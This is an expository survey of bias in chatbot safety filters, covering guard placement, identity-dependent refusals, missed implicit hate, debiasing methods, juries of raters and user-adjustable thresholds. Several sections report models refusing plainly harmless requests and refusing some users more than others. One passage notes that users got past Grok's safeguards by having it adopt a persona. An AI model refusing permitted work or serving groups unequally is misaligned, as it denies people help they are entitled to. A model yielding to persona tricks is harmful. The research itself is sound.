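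| Where the guard checks | Useful answers | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| User's message only | 47.8% | 1.28% |
| Chatbot's answer only | 85.7% | 2.40% |
| Both | 45.8% | 0.96% |

When the guard checked only the chatbot's answer, it let through more harm than when it checked only the user's message, but it blocked far fewer useful answers, probably because the chatbot already handled many risky messages safely. The gap in useful answers was smaller on 5,654 prompts from real chatbot users, who asked for harmful things much less often. On those prompts, 92.6% of the answers were useful when the guard checked only the answer, and 84.3% when it checked only the message.

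Checking the chatbot's output instead of the user's input could help speakers whose language is wrongly flagged, though Hu and colleagues didn't compare dialects or communities. If someone uses a reclaimed slur while asking how to renew a passport, an input guard may block the question, but the chatbot's answer, probably in standard English, would contain nothing to flag. An output check doesn't help when the topic triggers the guard. An answer about queer theory has to use the word "queer", so an output guard that flags the word will block the answer.

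The team also tried having a small model rewrite flagged answers instead of blocking them. The guard checked each rewrite before the user saw it. The share of useful answers rose from 85.7% to 95.0%, with no increase in harmful ones. Rewrites often passed the guard because they replaced specific terms with more general language, and some answers on subjects close to self-harm lost information about where to get help. A rewritten answer about queer theory could likewise pass because it no longer mentioned queer people.

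## Unequal refusals, and the abuse that filters miss

A chatbot may refuse a message that every guard model has let through. It may decline a harmless request because the request mentions a group or because of who seems to be asking. It may also carry out a hostile request that it would have declined if the target had been a different group.

### Harmless requests that name a group

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on harmless and hostile prompts from four public test sets. Two language models labelled each of about seven million answers as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Llama 3 8B refused a harmless prompt that includes the words "I am proud to be Jewish", on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

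On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. ToxiGen consists of statements rather than questions, so it is unclear what the user wants, which may make refusals more likely. The model refused 0.5% of prompts based on Wikipedia text.

Single words seem to trigger many of these refusals. When asked how to kill a Python process, a routine programming task, Llama 2 declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

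### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, had ChatGPT write short introductions for imaginary users, then put these before requests that GPT-3.5 sometimes refused. GPT-3.5 refused conservative-leaning political requests 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal users. It refused liberal-leaning requests 68% of the time for conservative users and 40% for liberal users. It also seemed to infer users' politics from their identity, and treated Black, female and younger users more like liberals.

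Asian-American users got the most refusals of any ethnic group, but each group had only five introductions. Refusals of requests for illegal or restricted information differed significantly between two sets of introductions written for the same ethnic group, so some of the gaps between groups on those requests may come from details in the introductions.

A second early study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), put user biographies before factual multiple-choice questions. As Haq and Saldías (2026) recount in *Dialect vs Demographics*, the three models it tested gave less accurate answers and withheld information more often when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or a home outside the United States.

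Haq and Saldías then ran their own test, asking Gemma 3 12B to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. In some prompts, the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Saying "Black" instead of "White" raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points, while saying "Singaporean" lowered it by 1.8 points.

The researchers attribute this to safety filters that react to identity terms, but only 38 of the 1,743 failures they counted were policy refusals such as "I cannot". In the other 1,705, the model responded without completing the text, for example by asking for the full prompt. The openings stop mid-sentence, so the model may simply have misinterpreted the task. These responses were still unequally distributed. The Black profile received 630 of them, or about 28% of its requests, and the model completed many of the same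 openings for other users.

Refusals fell sharply when the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in AAE or Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English. Haq and Saldías also call dialect a "jailbreak" for this reason, but leaving out the biography seems to account for the drop with AAE. By their counts, the model evaded 116 requests in AAE and 95 in standard English when there was no biography. Singlish may have had some effect of its own, since the model evaded only 16 requests in it. The other model in the study, Qwen3-VL-8B, never refused.

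Newer models differ in whom they disfavour. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models political survey questions, each time with one of 2,700 invented user profiles. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer Indigenous users 43% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for users of every other race. Even on healthcare, it refused 24.6% of questions from Indigenous users and 5.5% of those from white users.

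But Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused white users most often (11.9% and 22.0%). All three of these models also refused conservatives more often than liberals. For GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no user characteristic changed the refusal rate by more than five points, and most of the other models hardly refused at all. The questions asked the model to rate its own agreement with political positions. A developer might reasonably want it to decline such questions, but declining for one user and answering for another is harder to justify.

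The problem is smaller when users ask for everyday advice. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) examined 450 answers to mental health prompts and found that users who disclosed their identity did not get evasive answers. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found no refusals when GPT-4 and a LLaMA model gave career advice to users from eight identity groups. But with only 30 prompts per group, a model could refuse up to about 10% of such requests and still have a reasonable chance of refusing none in the test.

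### Hostile requests that succeed against some groups

When a request is hostile, a higher refusal rate means better protection. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested whether models protect all groups equally. In their example, a model refused to write stereotypes about Mexican people but listed "common stereotypes about French people".

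Researchers adapted 800 hostile prompts from an existing safety dataset so that any group could be the target. They filled in 41 groups to make 32,800 prompts, then sent these to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They counted an answer as a partial refusal if the model did what the user asked but added a disclaimer or an ethical warning.

The models refused most requests. People checked a sample of 500 answers and found that 86% were refusals. But refusal rates differed significantly between groups for every model and characteristic except gender in GPT-4o. Among nationalities, the rates were consistently near the highest for Mexicans and near the lowest for Americans, Canadians and French people. Among religions, all the models refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and least often when the targets were Taoists. Gemini and Llama refused attacks on transgender men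 and women more often than attacks on other men and women. All the models complied most often with requests to attack heterosexual people.

Khorramrouz and Levy also combined groups. Adding "transgender" to a nationality or religion with a low refusal rate often raised the rate substantially, while adding "men" or "women" to one with a high rate usually lowered it. This is consistent with the models reacting partly to the labels and not just to the hostility of the request.

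A developer could defend some of these differences, since jokes about men and jokes about transgender women may not do equal harm. That defence is weaker for the more extreme prompts, such as a request for a blog post calling a nationality unworthy of education and healthcare.

The refusal rates are more reliable than the compliance rates. The automatic labels matched human judgement very well for refusals (F1 of about 0.98) but poorly for compliance and partial refusals (0.52 to 0.58). The researchers ran each prompt only once, and all three models now have newer versions.

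Models were especially likely to refuse attacks on Jewish people, and Llama 3.1 8B was also especially likely to refuse harmless statements about them. Training that makes a model more likely to refuse whenever a group's name appears could easily produce both results.

### Equal refusal rates, opposite errors

A refusal rate alone can't show which error a group suffers. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 requests about each of two groups.

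| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 80 | 40 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 (25%) | 0 (0%) |
| Hostile requests | 20 | 60 |
| Hostile requests carried out | 0 (0%) | 20 (33%) |
| All requests refused | 40 | 40 |
| All errors | 20 | 20 |

The chatbot refuses a quarter of the harmless questions about group A and complies with a third of the abusive requests about group B. A developer who checked only the totals would conclude that it treats the groups equally, because it refuses 40% of the requests about each group and handles 80% of them correctly. To see the problem, the developer has to measure both errors separately for each group. Making the chatbot more cautious overall would help group B but probably hurt group A.

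Across models, too, a lower rate of one error doesn't reliably mean a higher rate of the other. On one of their test sets, Al Hasan and Biswas found that DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still answered 11.7% of the harmful ones unsafely. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both errors below 1%, which shows that a model can do well on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.40, so a moderate trade-off remains possible.

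Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than prominent racial and religious groups. Their clearest evidence comes from Airavata, which gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model. In one example, DeepSeek repeated a prompt's description of mentally ill people as "pathetic" and "hopeless".

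Other models don't fit the pattern as well. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers most often to prompts about women (0.20%) and Jewish people (0.19%), and DeepSeek-R1-7B to prompts about Jewish people (0.59%). Differences this small matter less than the choice of judge. Llama 3.1 8B's overall rate of unsafe answers was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The judges agreed almost perfectly on wrongful refusals, so comparisons of refusal rates are much more reliable.

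### Refusals that bias tests throw away

Many bias tests discard refusals before scoring, because a short "I can't help with that" contains little for a tool to score. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined what discarding them removes. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set of prompts, they asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. In another, they asked what should be done in cases like a request for housing assistance.

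Only Llama 3.1 8B refused any prompts. On the first set, it refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. On the second, it refused 58 and 33, a ratio of 1.76. A test that discarded refusals would not measure this difference.

Keeping the refusals didn't solve the problem. The researchers scored every answer with seven tools: two word lists, the Toxic-BERT classifier and four language models acting as judges. Toxic-BERT flagged none of the refusals. One of the word lists scored them as almost free of bias, so including them made the model look less biased against North Koreans, and the ratio of North Korean to American bias scores fell from 2.16 to 1.95 on the first set of prompts.

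The other word list, HurtLex, did appear to detect the unequal refusals. But its software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed that entry.

As a judge, Llama flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, ten of them as unequal service. Even a perfect judge would have had trouble spotting unequal refusals, because each judge assessed one answer at a time, and a single answer doesn't show which group the model refused more often. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias scores for completed answers.

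The original search for "I can't" missed 20 of Llama's refusals to North Korean prompts in the second set because they contained a curly apostrophe. Correcting this raised the ratio from 1.15 to 1.76.

The study shows that standard tests can miss unequal refusals, but it does not show how common they are. All the unequal refusals it found came from one small model, Llama, which may have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality itself.

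### What happens when safeguards fail

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes. It also called itself "MechaHitler". According to AP News' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025), xAI had pitched Grok as an alternative to its rivals' "woke AI". The company deleted posts on 9 July and later apologised.

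xAI blamed a software update that had made Grok susceptible to users' existing posts on X, including extremist ones. JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content* reports that Grok mirrored and amplified such material for 16 hours. xAI suspended Grok's posting, removed the faulty code and promised to publish its new system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

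xAI said the fault lay outside the underlying language model. If so, safety testing the model alone would not have revealed it, which is a good reason to also check a chatbot's posts before they go out. Praise for Hitler is explicit enough that even a fairly crude output filter could have stopped much of it.

The July episode was unusually blatant. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) studied 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. They found that Grok was generally robust against direct abuse, but users could get around its safeguards by having it adopt a persona or copy their tone.

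### Abuse without slurs

Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services, all of which missed implicit hate, and measured both errors on several datasets. The table compares results on Civil Comments, where the hate is mostly explicit, and ToxiGen, where much of it is implicit. Half the texts in each test were hateful.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed |
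|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Every service missed more hate on ToxiGen. Perspective almost never flagged a harmless ToxiGen text, but it missed three quarters of the hateful ones. The reported figure for how much ToxiGen hate OpenAI missed is probably too low. The test was balanced and OpenAI flagged 5.6% of the harmless texts, so the 70.3% accuracy the paper gives for it implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

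The problems are larger for some groups than the averages show. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people toxic, although half were harmless. It missed very little of the hate, but it would also have blocked almost any discussion of Jewish life. Most of the services often missed hate aimed at disabled people, which gives some support to Al Hasan and Biswas's concern about that group.

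Hartmann and colleagues hid parts of each misclassified text and measured how the score changed to find out which words caused the mistakes. Group names raised the scores of harmless texts above the threshold, while words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" helped hateful texts stay below it.

The researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses, depending on the service. In another 8% to 15%, the writer had replaced the group's usual name with a paraphrase or a coded term that the service didn't recognise. Of the harmless texts the services flagged, 6% to 9% were counter-speech, in which someone argues against hate and often has to repeat some of it.

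The researchers disputed the labels on some of the misses, judging 7% to 12% of them not hateful at all, and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. The tests date from 2024, and providers may have changed their services since.

Part of the problem was the choice of threshold. Most of the hateful ToxiGen texts scored below the cut-off, but Perspective still gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one about 83% of the time.

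## How developers can filter with less bias

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a developer has to change the classifier's training data, how people label it, the training method, or what happens to flagged text.

### Adding harmless examples

The oldest fix is to add harmless text containing the affected words to the filter's training data, as Dixon and colleagues did for Jigsaw's classifier. This works only for words the developer thinks of, and slang is easy to overlook.

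In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences from subtitles, Reddit posts and podcasts, covering more than 500 queer slang terms. Their first search returned 197,958 sentences, but most used words like "mother" and "read" in their ordinary sense. GPT-5 Mini could separate slang from ordinary uses only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.78), so the researchers checked 5,973 sentences by hand, and 33 volunteers labelled a sample.

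The toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus flagged 7.8% of the harmless sentences, and a version of HateBERT flagged 31.2%. Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some with drag slang such as "throw shade", which has roots in Black and Latine communities, scored just as high.

The team then trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, further on the collection. The model's bias fell for every group in WinoQueer, a test of anti-queer stereotypes designed with community input. Other text containing queer slang might not have the same effect. Across 25 training corpora, models that predicted the slang better tended to be more biased on WinoQueer, perhaps because ordinary corpora contain the slang mainly in hostile text or text by outsiders. However, the correlation was weak (−0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.67 to 0.07).

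If balancing goes too far and a group's name appears mostly in harmless training text, a classifier may learn to treat the name as a sign of safety and miss abuse. Developers can check for this by swapping group names in hateful sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) did so with four recent language models used as classifiers. Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate in the same statements about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. No other group had a clear gap in missed hate, so recent models seem to protect most groups about equally, at least on short template sentences.

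### Finding better raters

Extra examples don't help if people mislabel them. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, though the instructions may have influenced them. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) recommends recruiting raters who speak African American English or have expertise in it.

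Recruiting raters can be difficult even for a small study. Chance and colleagues wanted 15 raters for each of the three slurs they studied. Of the 54 people who volunteered, 21 finished the task and received a $45 gift card. The raters of the b-word left about 12% of their answers blank. One of them didn't feel comfortable judging posts that also contained slurs for groups they didn't belong to.

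Language models can label text much more cheaply than people can, but they reproduce the same bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated texts in AAE as more toxic than texts in standard English. The average gap in toxicity was 0.091, far smaller than the gaps for professional tone (0.774) and how educated the writer seemed (0.688). Even a small bias matters if a developer trains a filter on the labels, because it affects a whole dialect and more labels from the same models won't average it out.

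### Choosing a jury

Most developers combine the raters' labels for each comment into one, so the largest group of raters has the most influence. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead built a system that predicts how each rater would score a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts which films a customer will like. It uses the comment's text, the rater's earlier labels and the groups the rater belongs to.

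The developer then specifies a jury of 12, for example with equal numbers of men and women or with more Black jurors than the dataset would supply. The system draws suitable raters from the dataset, predicts each one's score on a scale from 0 to 4, and averages the scores. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median of the averages.

Suppose a comment contains a reclaimed slur, and the system predicts a score of 0.2 from members of the group and 1.5 from everyone else (these numbers are invented). If two of the 12 jurors are group members, the average is (2 × 0.2 + 10 × 1.5) ÷ 12, or about 1.28, and a filter that blocks anything above 1 blocks the comment. With five group members, the average falls to 0.96 and the filter allows it. The software can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which shows a developer how far the decision depends on who is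 on the jury. In this example, the smallest change is giving three more seats to group members.

Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments. A conventional classifier's scores differed from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average, and from Black raters' ratings by 1.12. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.61 and 0.65. A version that used the raters' groups but didn't distinguish between individuals had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling raters as individuals. This is consistent with Chance and colleagues' finding that people within the same community disagree.

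The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The moderators chose 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original dataset implied. Their juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. Whether those changes were improvements depends on whose judgement should count, and the method leaves that choice to the developer.

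A jury can include only the kinds of people who labelled the original data. The test data had ratings from 11,262 people, but only 54 were conservative Hispanic men. For small groups like this, the system has to rely more on raters who seem similar. Gordon and colleagues warn that the system could erase distinctive views while giving developers false confidence that they have included them.

Developers can also change the jury to suit the topic. In the paper's example, a tweet containing "#blm" gets six Black jurors in addition to six regular ones. But this keyword rule would miss a tweet in AAE about the weather, where Black jurors' knowledge of the dialect could matter just as much.

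### Debiasing a classifier automatically

Collecting new labels is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to train a fairer classifier on the biased labels they already have. Zhou and colleagues compared several of these methods on 86,000 tweets.

One method trains two models together. The first receives only the probability that a tweet is in each dialect, so it learns whatever link between dialect and toxicity the labels contain. This makes the main model less likely to learn the same link, and the developer discards the first model after training. Another method trains the classifier on only the third of the tweets whose labels were hardest for an earlier model to predict, because the easy examples are more likely to teach shortcuts, such as treating a dialect as a sign of abuse.

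Zhou and colleagues also tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version of a "toxic" tweet harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic.

| Training method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | All tweets by Black users flagged | All tweets by white users flagged |
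|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| With a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| On the hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| With relabelled AAE tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The dialect-only model made almost no difference. Training on the hardest third helped with harmless AAE tweets, but the classifier flagged Black users' tweets 1.84 times as often as white users' tweets, up from 1.74 with ordinary training. Relabelling worked best on both measures, reducing the ratio to 1.53. The last two columns include tweets that may have been toxic, so the ratio measures bias only if Black and white users write toxic tweets equally often.

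Reclaimed words remained a problem. The classifier trained on the hardest third flagged 85.7% of harmless tweets containing slurs or words like "queer", the same share as after ordinary training. A variant of the two-model method, in which the first model was given only swear words, slurs and identity terms, lowered this to 71.4%, but the classifier's overall F1 score fell from 92.3 to 86.9. The published rates imply that only about 14 of the 553 test tweets with such words were labelled harmless, so the improvement amounts to about two tweets. The training data probably also contained few friendly uses of these words, which limits what any training method can learn from it.

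Zhou and colleagues warn that the relabelling wasn't reliable enough for a real product either. GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE, and its rewrites often dropped swear words, so an insulting tweet could look harmless once rewritten. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the new labels, they agreed with 84% on average.

Iftimie and Zinn (2025) also found that simple methods could narrow the gap between dialects, but that success depended heavily on how they built the training set. Their report, *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, was first written in 2020.

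### Preparing for new kinds of text

A classifier trained on online comments may also do badly on a chatbot's writing. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum where toxic comments contain more grammatical mistakes. A classifier could learn to rely on the mistakes and then miss abuse from a chatbot because it is grammatical. The paper doesn't discuss dialect, but the same shortcut could lead a classifier to flag AAE, whose grammar differs from standard English.

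Researchers have tried a family of methods called invariant learning. The developer divides the training comments into groups, for instance by how many identity terms they contain, and penalises the classifier for relying on patterns that don't hold across the groups. The developer hopes that patterns that hold in every group will also hold in new text.

Researchers trained classifiers on Civil Comments and tested them on human-labelled text from GPT-3. When they chose the settings using only the comments, none of the alternative training methods did significantly better than ordinary training. When they chose the settings using labelled samples of GPT-3's text, one method reduced the classifier's loss on one of the two test sets from 1.02 to 0.69. The classifier was still a poor filter, with an F1 score of only 0.18 on that test set.

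Perspective performed poorly on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance, its agreement with human raters was 0.36 for GPT-3's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts and 0.15 for statements that GPT-3 wrote in the voice of people in heated arguments. Before relying on a classifier, a developer therefore needs people to label samples of the chatbot's own output. If the chatbot is meant to write in AAE, the samples have to include AAE.

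### Tagging toxic text instead of deleting it

Pretraining filters use the same classifiers to select pages for deletion. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) instead kept the toxic pages and labelled them as toxic in the training data.

In one study, researchers cut a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. They put a label such as "This is a toxic post" before 90% of the samples that scored 0.5 or higher, and one such as "This is a non-toxic post" before 90% of those that scored below 0.1. They left the other samples unchanged. A model trained on this corpus learns what usually follows each label, so a developer can ask for clean text by putting the non-toxic label before a user's prompt.

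Across four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, tagging lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation on RealToxicityPrompts by about 61% on average. Replacing the toxic samples with clean ones lowered it by 17%. For a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5% and 19.6%, respectively. Most of the benefit of tagging depended on putting the sentence before the prompt, since the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller without it.

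Tagging didn't reduce the models' general ability, and it improved their recognition of offensive text by 1.3%. Replacing the toxic samples improved recognition by 2.5%, so recognition could improve without keeping abuse in the corpus. But when the researchers deleted whole toxic documents from a small model's corpus without replacing them, recognition fell by 8%.

Perspective's biases can still affect a tagged model. The earlier sentence about a gay chemistry teacher scored about 0.25, so it would get no tag. A similar sentence that didn't mention his sexuality might score low enough to be tagged non-toxic. The model could learn that "non-toxic" text rarely mentions gay people and then avoid mentioning them. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that bias in Perspective could affect their method but didn't report results by group or dialect.

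Clean text can also be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt mentioned a woman's assertion about "all African-Americans". The ordinary model's output called them lazy. The tagged model's output was polite, but its claim that those in Philadelphia "have been treated as equals when it comes to voting rights" could play down real discrimination.

Even so, tagging is easier to undo than deletion. If the non-toxic sentence makes a model avoid AAE, the developer can drop that sentence from the prompt without retraining. But as with the model trained on 4chan text, publishing the weights removes the protection, because anyone who downloads the model can prompt it with the toxic sentence to generate abuse.

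### Rewriting a flagged answer

A developer who can't improve the classifier can reduce the harm from its mistakes by rewriting flagged answers instead of blocking them, as Hu and colleagues did at Microsoft. Blocking had removed 120 of the 1,250 answers (9.6%), and rewriting reduced that to three. People judged all 117 rewritten answers safe. The classifier had not flagged any of the 30 harmful answers that still reached users.

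Many of the recovered answers were still refusals. A refusal counted as useful if it addressed the user's request rather than just giving a stock reply. In a separate review of 109 rewrites, 72 were refusals, which averaged 61 words, down from 326 in the originals. The other 37 kept much of the original substance and averaged 248 words, down from 382. Many of the test prompts were deliberately harmful, so a refusal was often the right response. When a harmless question sets off the guard, a polite refusal is better for the user than an unexplained "I don't know", but it still doesn't answer the question.

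The rewriting step took about half a second on Microsoft's internal system. A bigger drawback is that the product has to hold back the whole answer until the guard has checked it, or withdraw text the user has already started to read. Some developers avoid the extra step by training the chatbot itself to answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the dangerous details.

Checking only the answer isn't enough for AI agents, which can act before they reply. If an agent sends an abusive email, rewriting its report to the user won't help the recipient. Hu and colleagues note that agents may need checks on the user's message or on each action. Checking each action seems better for people who write in AAE or use reclaimed slurs, because the filter then evaluates the email rather than the wording of their request.

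### How much of the conflict is avoidable

Welbl and colleagues found that filtering made their models worse at handling text about and by minorities, but they thought less biased classifiers could ease the conflict between safety and fairness. Several of these repairs support that view and suggest that developers can reduce some of the unfair errors without giving up safety. Zhou and colleagues' classifier trained on the hardest third flagged fewer harmless AAE tweets, and its overall F1 score rose slightly, from 92.3 to 92.6. Jury learning predicted Black raters' judgements much better, and its average error for white raters also fell, from 0.87 to 0.60. Rewriting recovered blocked answers without letting more harm through.

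Better knowledge of language would remove other errors. Some of the largest gaps between Perspective's scores and those of Chance and colleagues' raters were on a post about smoking 20 cigarettes, which used the British slang word that is also an anti-gay slur, and a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname. A classifier that recognised the slang and the song could score both correctly without knowing who had posted them.

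Other errors are unavoidable as long as the filter uses only the text. Suppose 100 people send the same message containing a reclaimed slur. Sixty belong to the group the slur targets and mean it kindly, and 40 are outsiders who mean it as an insult. A filter that blocks the message makes 60 mistakes, and one that allows it makes 40. Training can't get the number below 40, because the filter gives every copy of the message the same score. The example is simplified, but Dorn and colleagues' raters did judge far more texts harmful when they imagined an outsider had written them.

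A developer could give the filter information about the user's identity, but abusers can lie, and some of the people who would benefit most have reasons to keep their identity private. The information also wouldn't settle every case. When Chance and colleagues told raters to assume that a writer belonged to their own community, the raters still agreed only slightly on whether a moderation system should report the post (0.17 to 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

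The raters agreed somewhat more on whether a post was derogatory (0.19 to 0.33). When they considered a post derogatory, the writer's identity usually made little difference to whether they wanted it reported. A filter that looked for derogatory meaning rather than slurs might therefore need information about the writer's identity less often. This is a tentative result from 21 raters, and the differences were not statistically significant.

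In an ordinary chat, a developer can avoid having to work out who wrote a text by checking only the model's replies. A social network has to check what users write, because it must decide whether other people should see it.

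## Letting users set the threshold: the recourse experiment

Usually only one person reads a chatbot's reply, so if a filter can't determine whether a phrase will offend that person, the product can ask them. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien and colleagues built such a filter and tested it with 30 volunteers. They call it a form of algorithmic recourse, an idea from research on automated decisions such as lending.

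### Recourse in lending

Lenders often use a model to decide who gets credit. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defined recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model by changing facts about themselves that they can change. For example, an applicant can pay off a debt but can't change their age.

US law requires lenders to give the main reason for refusing credit, but the applicant may not know from that reason what to do about it. Ustun and colleagues wrote software that lists changes, each enough to reverse the decision. In their invented example, a rejected applicant could go from five credit cards to three, or cut a debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

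The software works on linear classifiers, which multiply each fact about the applicant by a weight and approve the loan if the total reaches a threshold. Given an applicant's current details *x*, it looks for the easiest set of changes *a* that makes *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1, where *f* is the classifier and +1 means approval. It considers only changes the applicant could really make. If no such *a* exists, the applicant has no recourse, and the lender will keep refusing them for as long as it uses the model. Even a perfectly accurate model can leave some people without recourse if it relies on a fact they can't change. An applicant may also have recourse at one threshold but not at a stricter one.

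Applied literally to a chatbot, this would mean leaving the filter alone and telling users how to reword their questions. Speakers of African American English (AAE) would have to switch to standard English, as many already do. And rewording would fail whenever the answer has to name a group.

Chien and colleagues let the user change the filter instead of addressing the question. They define recourse more broadly, as the ability of a person affected by a model to change its prediction or output.

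### Two thresholds

The filter has a lower threshold, *h*\*, and an upper one, *h*max. The platform sets both, and users decide what happens to phrases that score between them. Chien and colleagues reason that a platform may need to be strict about text that could get it into legal trouble but can be more flexible about legal text that merely offends some people.

In the study, *h*\* was 0.35 and *h*max was 0.7. (One sentence in the paper describes *h*\* as the higher threshold, but the algorithm and the accompanying figure both treat it as the lower.)

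The filter first removes stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). It then gets a Perspective score for every remaining two-word and three-word phrase, and the highest score determines what the filter does.

| Highest phrase score | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | The answer |
| From 0.35 to just under 0.7 | A choice |
| 0.7 or above | The default message |

In the middle range, the chatbot tells the user which two phrases scored highest. It also lists the top three of Perspective's categories, such as insult or identity attack, with their scores. It then asks whether the user wants to see the answer. If the user declines, the filter hides the answer and blocks the phrase for the rest of the session.

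If the user accepts, the chatbot shows the answer and asks how to treat similar ones. The user can exempt the phrase from future scoring or put off the decision, in which case the chatbot may ask again. According to the paper's text, the user can also block the phrase from then on, but the published algorithm has no step for this.

Scoring phrases makes it possible to tell users what set off the filter, but it also gives a long answer many chances to fail. An answer with 40 words left after the first step contains 39 two-word phrases and 38 three-word ones, and any of these 77 can make it fail. The phrases also lose their context. Many lists of stop words include "not", so "it is not wrong to be gay" could reach Perspective as "wrong gay".

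### An answer about bisexual erasure

One of the answers that toxicity scoring flagged in the study described bi-erasure, the erasure of bisexual people and their experiences, as a serious issue. It added that bisexual people have higher rates of mental illness. Suppose that the highest-scoring phrase was "bisexual people", with a score of 0.52. (The paper doesn't give the real score.)

The chatbot tells the user that its answer contains "bisexual people" and perhaps "erasure bisexual", and that these may count as an identity attack. The user asks to see the answer, finds nothing wrong with it and exempts "bisexual people". Later answers containing that phrase will pass the filter if nothing else in them scores 0.35 or more.

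The exemption covers only the phrase, not the topic, so an answer about "bisexual women" could prompt the same question. The exemption also applies however the chatbot uses the phrase, so if the model later insulted bisexual people, the filter would have to catch the insult through some other phrase. If "bisexual people" had scored 0.72, the user would have got "I don't know" and no offer.

The upper threshold probably limits how much the design can do for reclaimed slurs. Chance and colleagues list the posts on which Perspective and their raters disagreed most. For three casual posts containing the n-word, Perspective's identity-attack score was at least 0.72 higher than the share of raters who would report the post if a Black person had written it, so the scores themselves must have been at least 0.72. If a chatbot's answer contained phrases that scored that high, the user could not ask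 to see the answer.

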